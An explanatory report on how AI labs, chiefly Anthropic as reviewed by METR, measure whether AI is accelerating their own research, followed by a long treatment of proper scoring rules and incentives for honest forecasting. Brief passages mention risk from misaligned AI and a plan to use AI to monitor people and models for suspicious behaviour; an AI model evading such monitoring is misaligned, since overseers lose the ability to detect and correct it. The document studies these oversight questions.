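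The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used tools from early 2025, and few had much practice with them. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February that the design was becoming unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do even half of their tasks without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working on different tasks at once.

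METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The most trustworthy way to measure AI's effect on people's work is becoming harder to use as that effect grows, and the easy alternative for labs is to ask the people themselves.

In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this variation must be real, since the model helps more with some jobs than with others. Some probably comes from people defining productivity gains differently. For example, an employee who finishes a task in half the time may also take on tasks she wouldn't have bothered with before, and it isn't obvious how she should count them.

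Anthropic later reported a staff survey on its more capable Mythos model that suggested a fourfold gain in productivity. The AI safety group Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that a true fourfold gain should drastically change people's expectations of how soon powerful AI would arrive. Redwood wanted Anthropic to define the gain precisely and to state how large the company and its senior researchers believed it was. Ideally, an outside party would run the survey. Redwood added that Anthropic could reasonably leave the answers out of its system cards if it didn't think they were informative.

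### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Even an accurate report of personal speed-up would not show how much faster a lab's models are improving. Researchers also think about what to try, read results and talk to colleagues, so if AI speeds up only their coding, the rest of the job limits how much more they can achieve.

By the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic had risen eightfold. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality.

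In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model of what an eightfold increase in code would mean for a researcher's output as a whole. He treated research as a combination of code and everything else, and assumed that people divide their time sensibly between the two. In the simplest version of the model:

researcher's speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time originally spent on coding)

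A researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now produces eight times as much code gets a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If she used to spend 30% of her time coding, the speed-up is only about 1.9. The first figure stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 across a fair range of assumptions about how easily extra code can replace other work. The speed-up is much smaller than the increase in code mainly because, when code takes less effort to produce, people write a lot of code that is worth less to them. They test ideas that they would once have dismissed as not worth the trouble.

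Kwa stressed that the assumptions and conclusion were his own and that others at METR disagreed. The model also covers only the productivity of individual researchers. A lab has other bottlenecks, above all the computing power it needs to run experiments and train models, which researchers still have to share even if each has twice as many ideas to test. In its own policy, Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

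### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic look at earlier signs of acceleration, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient. By the time of its August risk report, covering models up to July 15, Anthropic was using leading indicators, which can show a change in pace before finished models do. Anthropic still considered the most serious harms unlikely, but raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

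The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold was a factor of two, so the statement appeared to show clearly that AI had not reached it.

METR also had access to the private version, which expressed much less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private report's figures, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

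METR was right about this. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure plausibly lies between about 1.4 and 2.7, which is about as uncertain as the benchmark estimate METR published later. The chance that the true figure is above two is then about 46%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would reduce that somewhat. Even so, a reader of the public version would hardly have guessed that the odds may have been close to even. Anthropic could have stated a probability in no more space than "not yet by a factor of 2", without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

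METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. METR did not put a number on this, but it reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

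The judgement was difficult partly because Anthropic had to decide what had caused the acceleration, since a doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused its speed-up in 2025, but it believed AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. The cause could also affect the baseline. The policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. If the speed-up in late 2025 was unrelated to AI, the faster pace arguably belongs in the baseline, and progress would have to be faster still to count as a doubling.

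### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger investigation into whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI, and interviewed about 15 people. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

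Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two possible reasons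 for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 80% of the old rate of progress and everything else about 20%. METR stressed that this split was very uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about it. One interviewee said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

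Anthropic had also been polling its staff on Slack, much less formally than in February. Employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. In October the average answer was about twelve times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold speed-up for the company could both be true. For example, an experiment might take five days of a researcher's work and five days of computing. If AI makes the researcher twelve times faster, her part takes about 0.4 days, but the computing still takes five. The whole experiment takes about 5.4 days instead of ten, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. This example is too simple, since she can prepare other experiments while she waits, but they will also need chips. Staff may just as easily be overestimating their own speed-up, as the developers in METR's trial did. The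 poll results fit either explanation, so they are a poor guide to whether Anthropic has reached its threshold.

METR's own judgement is also limited, because it did not ask to use the unreleased models itself and most of its evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the gains may not carry over to messier work, but still considered the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

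The team took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One member had been discussing a job with the company and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a lab's redactions. This puts it in a similar position to staff who depend on a manager's approval, so using outsiders doesn't entirely remove the problem.

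### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included measures of how fast training methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

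Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them on X, in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but he gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

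This argument is reasonable. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast for anyone to control, publishing instructions for speeding it up could increase that danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular deletion. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal that Congress should subpoena the evidence.

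A detailed forecast of a future model's training might well help a competitor, but just the probability that Anthropic's rate of progress will have doubled by a certain date would help much less, and the public could later check it.

### A threshold met by expectation

Within a week of METR's publications, Anthropic changed its official position in the documents it had to file with regulators before selling shares to the public. Misleading investors in these documents can have legal consequences. Zinner compared the three versions.

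The first, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 the company added that this had happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and the future models it expected to build, not on its observations of current models.

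The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The system card and the filing are compatible because the card covered a single model, while the filing covered the pace of all the company's research, including models it had yet to build.

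In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Zinner argues that this makes it important for the policy to let expectations count. Benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind the new models is done, so a lab that waits for proof will always find out late. Anthropic had just admitted that it had found out late before, so acting on a forecast was the more cautious choice.

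Some observers thought the forecast was hardly needed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' assessment, had already written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. She was less cautious than most of the researchers who had considered the July evidence, but she was looking at data from three months later.

The practical consequences are still unclear. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy includes plans for a company in this position to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models.

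Anthropic could nevertheless learn from the forecast in its November 10 announcement if it stated the forecast precisely. The company expects its future models to cause or sustain a doubling in the rate of progress. Someone there must have some idea of how likely that is and when it would show up in the data, but the filing does not name the models, give a probability or set a date. Whatever happens to Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the forecast was good, and the staff who made it may not be able to either.

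## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

If Anthropic's staff had put a probability and a date on the forecast behind the November filing, the company could later have scored them on it. The formula would have mattered, because some formulas reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

The simplest scoring rule gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happened as her score. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses a die roll to show that this rule rewards dishonest forecasts. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 points, but one who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 0% would average even more. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

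### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The two best-known proper scoring rules date from the early 1950s. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the best possible score is zero. The same forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it doesn't.

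It takes a few lines of algebra to prove that the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, she expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects only how uncertain she is. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero if she is honest and positive otherwise, so it is how much worse she expects to score by misreporting. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. If she reports 5%, she expects 0.1825, which is 0.0225 worse. If her employer pays $10,000 per Brier point, misreporting costs her $225 on average.

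A similar proof works for the logarithmic score. The expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that any misreport worsens the forecaster's expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) contrasts them with scores that depend only on which side of a threshold a forecast falls, which can be proper without being strictly proper. If a lab tightens safeguards at 20% and scores staff only on whether they were on the right side of 20%, someone who believes the probability is 19% gets the same score by reporting 1%.

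### When approval is worth more than the score

A forecaster at a lab may also gain by pleasing her boss. Let approval be worth *k* dollars for each unit by which her reported probability falls, where a unit is the whole distance from 100% to 0%, and let a Brier point be worth *B* dollars. Her net gain from shading her forecast downwards is

*k*(*p* − *q*) − *B*(*p* − *q*)²

which is greatest when

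*q* = *p* − *k*/(2*B*)

With *B* at $10,000 and *k* at $1,000, approval is worth $10 per percentage point, and she reports 5 points less than she believes. If she believes 20%, she reports 15%, which lowers her expected bonus by $25 but gains her $50 worth of approval.

The Brier score does little to deter small lies because the cost of a lie grows with the square of the distance between the reported probability and the forecaster's actual belief. The first percentage point of shading costs this forecaster $1 and earns her $10. Raising *B* to $50,000 would reduce her shading to one percentage point, but no finite bonus would eliminate it.

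A proper score helps only when it outweighs the career gains from shading, and approval could easily be worth more than $10 a point. If a forecast ten points lower raises her chance of a $50,000 promotion by two percentage points, it is worth $1,000 to her, or $100 a point. With a Brier point still worth $10,000, she would then want to shade by 50 points and would report 0% for every risk she thought was below 50%. The lab would pay bonuses but learn almost nothing about the risks it most wants to distinguish.

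Outweighing them can be expensive. A lab that paid 20 people $10,000 × (1 − Brier score) on each of 50 questions could owe nearly $10 million. It could recover some of that by paying lower salaries, but staff would bear more risk. It may be cheaper to reduce *k*, for example by hiding individual forecasts from the managers who decide promotions.

### Why a prize for the best forecaster rewards exaggeration

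A single prize for the best total score costs much less, and most forecasting competitions work this way. But it makes the score improper, because contestants care about beating each other.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters competing for a prize. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating makes her forecast less accurate but, by her own estimate, quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

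Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a data science site, to forecast college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that even the best forecaster can sometimes improve her chance of winning by misreporting her probabilities. Many organisers assume that honesty wins if there are enough questions. In the paper's example, one contestant knows that each event is 90% likely to go a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90% throughout, she beats them as long as more than 70% of the events go her way. If she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60%, so she moves her forecasts towards her rivals' to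 improve her chance of winning. The paper also found a case in which two contestants stay roughly honest because each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will report.

A lab that ran an ordinary contest might therefore get exaggerated forecasts from its weaker forecasters and timid ones from its best.

### A lottery that keeps contestants honest

Witkowski and his co-authors proved that no contest can guarantee a strict incentive for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With *n* forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

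1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others)

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. She can't change the others' scores, so she gets the best chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and she does that by being honest. In the 80% and 90% example, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

That difference is small, and it shrinks as the contest grows. When there are several questions, the mechanism averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. If 20 staff share a $100,000 prize over 50 questions, a Brier point on any one question is worth only $100. If the boss's approval were worth 20 cents for each percentage point of shading, that would be enough to make someone shade a forecast by ten points. The lottery solves the problem of rivalry between forecasters, but a lab would still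 have to deal with their incentive to please the boss.

The lottery also often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster, since with *n* forecasters nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, or 10% in a group of 20. In a second version, the organisers hold a separate lottery for each question, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version needs the questions to be independent, and many of a lab's questions wouldn't be, because dozens of them would resolve the same way if AI progress sped up.

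### Risk aversion, easy questions and collusion

Paying people by their Brier score makes honest forecasts their best choice only if they are risk neutral, meaning that they care about the average payment and not how much it varies. A risk-averse forecaster shifts her forecast towards 50%, because a forecast of exactly 50% pays the same whatever happens. In an extreme case, someone with no other income whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her bonus would report about 26% when she believed 20%. People with large salaries would probably distort their forecasts much less. The lab can also avoid the problem by paying in chances of a fixed prize, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize, however they feel about risk. For example, a Brier score of 0.04 could earn a 96% chance of winning $1,000.

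Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores without becoming more accurate. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) points out that good scores are easier to get on events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. An honest, perfectly informed forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on questions with a 5% chance, where lower is better. An employee who forecasts only whether the next model will fail a test that is far too hard for it will therefore seem very skilled.

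The lab can limit comparisons to questions that everyone answered, but this may leave too few. Earthquake researchers had the same problem because some forecasters left parts of the map blank. Other researchers devised a score based on gambling to handle the gaps, but Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that it was generally improper. It is simpler to assign the questions and require an answer to each.

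Colleagues can also profit by colluding, even under a proper score. If one believes 20% and another 60%, they can both report 40% and share their bonuses. Their combined Brier score is then 0.08 lower whether or not the event happens, so at $10,000 a point they are guaranteed an extra $800. The lab learns their average opinion, but not that they disagreed. Collecting forecasts separately makes collusion harder, but colleagues can still agree on a number beforehand.

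### Scoring forecasts of rare disasters

The Brier score is poorly suited to small risks with terrible consequences. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, the expected penalties for forecasting something else are:

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who calls the disaster impossible does better on average than one who says 3%. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that, for events less likely than not, a forecast of 0% beats any forecast of more than twice the true chance. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast ten times too low does worse on average than one three times too high. This suits a lab better, because dismissing a real danger can do more harm there than overstating it.

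The logarithmic score also discourages shading better at low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 1% and gets $10 worth of approval for each percentage point she takes off her forecast. If the lab pays $10,000 per Brier point, she reports 0%. If it pays $10,000 per logarithmic point, she reports about 0.91%, because the penalty climbs steeply as her forecast approaches zero.

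But the lab would have to fine her about $47,000 if the disaster happened, or an infinite amount if she had said 0%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the infinite penalty by comparing it to the bankruptcy of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. An employer can't collect an infinite fine, though it could refuse forecasts below, say, 0.01%. Witkowski's lotteries can't use the logarithmic score because they need scores with a fixed maximum and minimum.

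*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the logarithmic score for decisions about unlikely, high-impact events. The choice of rule can affect which forecasters look good. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers found that conclusions about forecasts of world events varied greatly with the rule used. A lab should therefore choose its rule before seeing any results.

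A lab should also avoid judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened. After a serious incident, managers will naturally look for the person who warned them, but someone who predicts disaster every month will have warned them every time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that looking only at extreme outcomes is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict.

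Payments made after the event can't reward honest forecasts of the very worst disasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee forecasting whether her company will go bankrupt. She won't get her bonus if it does, so she has an incentive to say 0% whatever she believes. A bonus for forecasting a global catastrophe has the same flaw.

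### Forecasts that nobody can check soon

A lab may want to know how many people a model would have harmed without its safeguards, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The first question will never resolve, and the second will resolve too late to affect forecasters' bonuses.

Other questions are merely expensive to settle. A lab that can't afford an outside test of every claim about a model can test a random tenth of them. Lehmann notes that a proper score stays proper even if the lab might not check the forecast. But the incentive shrinks in proportion to the chance of a check. To limit the forecaster in the earlier example to 5 points of shading, the lab would have to offer $100,000 per Brier point instead of $10,000.

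When forecasts can't be checked, the lab can compare forecasters with each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person for getting close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about that group's median.

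That argument needs several assumptions. In the paper's simplest model, at least one person always makes a serious effort, everyone knows this, and everyone expects serious effort to lead to the same answer. Otherwise the forecasters might settle on something easier, such as the first number that comes up in a search or, inside a lab, whatever the boss is known to think.

Private information creates another problem, because a forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't scores better by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody in a group of 50 finds it. In a group of five, that chance is 59%, and a lab may have only five people with access to an unreleased model.

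The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten short-term questions, about topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, so that they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier score group. Lehmann points out that predicting superforecasters is easier to justify than predicting a group no better than your own, so the experiment didn't fully test the original idea.

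In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and their median forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 with no change of policy was well below the actual number, just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

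*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. A lab could try this with outside panels, whose members are less likely than employees to know each other or the chief executive's opinion.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, asks people only for a verdict. For example, two analysts might test a model separately, with each test right 80% of the time and everyone initially putting the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. An analyst whose result is "dangerous" should think there is a 50% chance that her colleague got the same result. If her result is "safe", she should put the chance that her colleague got "dangerous" at 24%. The lab converts her verdict into the matching probability and gives it a Brier score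 against her colleague's verdict. If her colleague reports honestly, she expects the best score by reporting honestly too.

For the conversion, the lab has to know what everyone believed beforehand and how they interpret the evidence. The analysts can also earn more by always saying "safe" than by answering honestly, but the lab then learns nothing about the model. In this example, two honest analysts average a Brier score of about 0.20, while two who always say "safe" get 0.06 (lower is better).

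Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game repeatedly. The workers soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid better, while a group paid a fixed fee was more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed fee.

Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People earn points if their answer is more common than predicted, and the lab doesn't need to know anyone's initial beliefs. If 30% of staff say that a model has crossed a threshold and staff had typically predicted 20%, each of that 30% gets ln(30/20), or 0.41 points. The remaining 70% each get ln(70/80), or −0.13. Everyone also gets points for predicting the shares accurately. The idea is that people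 who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each person should expect her honest answer to be the one that is more common than predicted.

This works in theory if everyone starts from the same beliefs, everyone else is honest, and the group is large. The original version also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't take an exact probability.

Most experiments on the truth serum tested whether people answer more honestly when told that honesty will maximise their reward, without an explanation of the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works surprisingly well. Weaver and Prelec (2013) found that people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, people said they would donate 77%, or 47% if they had been told that the scoring rewarded honesty. In another of their experiments, participants weren't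 told this but saw their scores after each question. Their answers became more accurate, which is some evidence that the formula itself works.

AI researchers would probably look up the formula and notice that it doesn't always reward honesty. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any of them yet for science, policy or business. A lab would do better to spend its effort turning vague questions into ones it can check.

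### Whether money improves accuracy

Money can improve accuracy as well as participation. The clearest evidence comes from Karger's experiment, in which every group could win five $100 prizes. In the group with no incentive to be accurate, the prizes went to random participants who finished the survey, so only the link to accuracy differed. Linking the prizes to Brier scores reduced the typical participant's error by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though rewarding only the top five in theory encourages exaggeration.

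The improvement probably came from effort. Participants competing on Brier scores spent a median of 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for those whose prizes were random, and consulted slightly more sources. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) that shows the effect of effort more directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes was correct, and could do extra unpaid work to see more evidence. Those whose pay depended on the right answer did the most extra work, those with a fixed fee did the least, and people who did more of it guessed more accurately.

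These were short online tasks that paid small sums. A $100 prize would hardly interest a well-paid AI researcher, who may already care about being right. Money should help most when a good forecast takes tedious work that nobody would otherwise do, such as reading hundreds of test logs.

Choosing the right people may matter more than offering prizes. Karger's experiment also included 17 superforecasters, who spent a median of more than two hours on the same questions. Their typical error was about a third of a standard deviation lower than the error of participants competing on Brier scores. This gap was larger than the one the prizes produced.

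## Telling skill from luck in a forecaster's record

A lab can identify its best forecasters from their track records, meaning their scored histories of resolved forecasts, though a short track record mostly reflects luck. Reputation is a poor substitute, since confident people gain influence whether or not they are accurate.

### Building a track record

Each entry in the record needs the exact question, the rule for resolving it, the forecaster's probability and the date. Forecasters can add new forecasts but can't edit old ones. Someone with no stake in the answer resolves each question and scores everyone who forecast it. Noting what each forecaster had seen also helps, because an engineer who forecasts a benchmark score after watching half the test run has an easier job than a colleague who forecast it a month earlier.

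When staff haven't all answered the same questions, the lab can standardise their scores by subtracting the average score on each question and dividing by the spread of scores on that question. This adjusts for difficulty, but only if enough people answered each question. *Who has the best probabilities?* concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events. A lab therefore couldn't fairly rank its biosecurity staff against its cybersecurity staff if each team forecast only its own subject.

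A forecaster's average Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of events that happened, and it is the same for everyone who answered the same questions. To find the other two, the lab groups a person's forecasts by the probability she stated. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and *f*, so it measures how well she separates likely events from unlikely ones. (Researchers usually call it "resolution", which is also their word for settling a question.)

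Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One analyst forecasts 30% for every event. Her calibration is perfect but her discrimination is zero, so her Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. A second analyst forecasts 20% for 60 events, of which six happen, and 50% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. Her forecasts are ten percentage points off in both groups, which adds 0.01 to the 0.21, but her discrimination subtracts 0.06, so she scores 0.16.

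The second analyst is more useful despite her worse calibration. The lab can tell her to say 10% where she now says 20%, and 60% where she says 50%. Adjusting the first analyst's numbers wouldn't help, because they contain no information about which events are more likely.

### Why it can take 475 questions

Suppose a lab asks about many unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%. One forecaster honestly says 5% every time, and another says 1%. When an event doesn't happen, the one who said 1% does better by 0.0024 Brier points. When an event does happen, the honest forecaster does better by 0.0776. Her average advantage per question is

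0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016

The standard deviation of the gap on a single question, which measures how much luck moves it, is about 0.017, or more than ten times her advantage. Averaging over *N* questions divides the effect of luck by √*N*. Her lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

0.0016 = 2 × 0.01744 ÷ √*N*

which gives an *N* of about 475. After ten questions, there is a 60% chance that none of the events has happened and the less accurate forecaster is ahead.

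In general, if one forecaster reports the true chance *p* and another is off by *d*, the lab needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² independent questions:

| True chance | Other forecaster says | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 400 |
| 30% | 5% | 54 |
| 5% | 1% | 475 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1,960 |

A lab makes only a handful of major capability forecasts a year. At five a year, it would take 95 years to collect the 475 questions needed to tell the 5% forecaster from the 1% forecaster. The logarithmic score would reduce that to about 300 questions, or 60 years. Even the analyst who said 30% when her boss said 5% would need about 11 years to show that she was the better forecaster.

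Identifying the best forecaster in a large group is harder still. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In a one-on-one comparison, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with 15 about three-quarters of the time. Yet the tournament's winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. A few of the many slightly worse contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions, and so outscored them.

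Better forecasters won more often when Aldous assumed that nobody was close to the true probabilities, but still less often than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, although, as he acknowledges, people who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest test of whether forecasting skill lasts. From 2011 to 2015, five university teams competed in its tournaments to forecast world events. Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012.

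*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, see the crowd's forecasts, join a team or trade in a prediction market. Volunteers who answered at least 25 questions in a year received a fixed payment, regardless of accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of participants, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

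Mellers, Stone and colleagues (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015) followed 743 people who took part in both years of the study, excluding superforecasters. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of about 15 questions each. Over the rest of the two years, the groups' scores differed by an average of about half a standard deviation. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others.

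The researchers could learn this much from 25 questions, when the earlier example needed 475, partly because they compared the averages of two large groups from opposite ends of the ranking. It also helped that most of the questions weren't about very rare events and that people's forecasts could differ by far more than four points. But comparing group averages doesn't show whether the tenth-best person is really better than the fiftieth.

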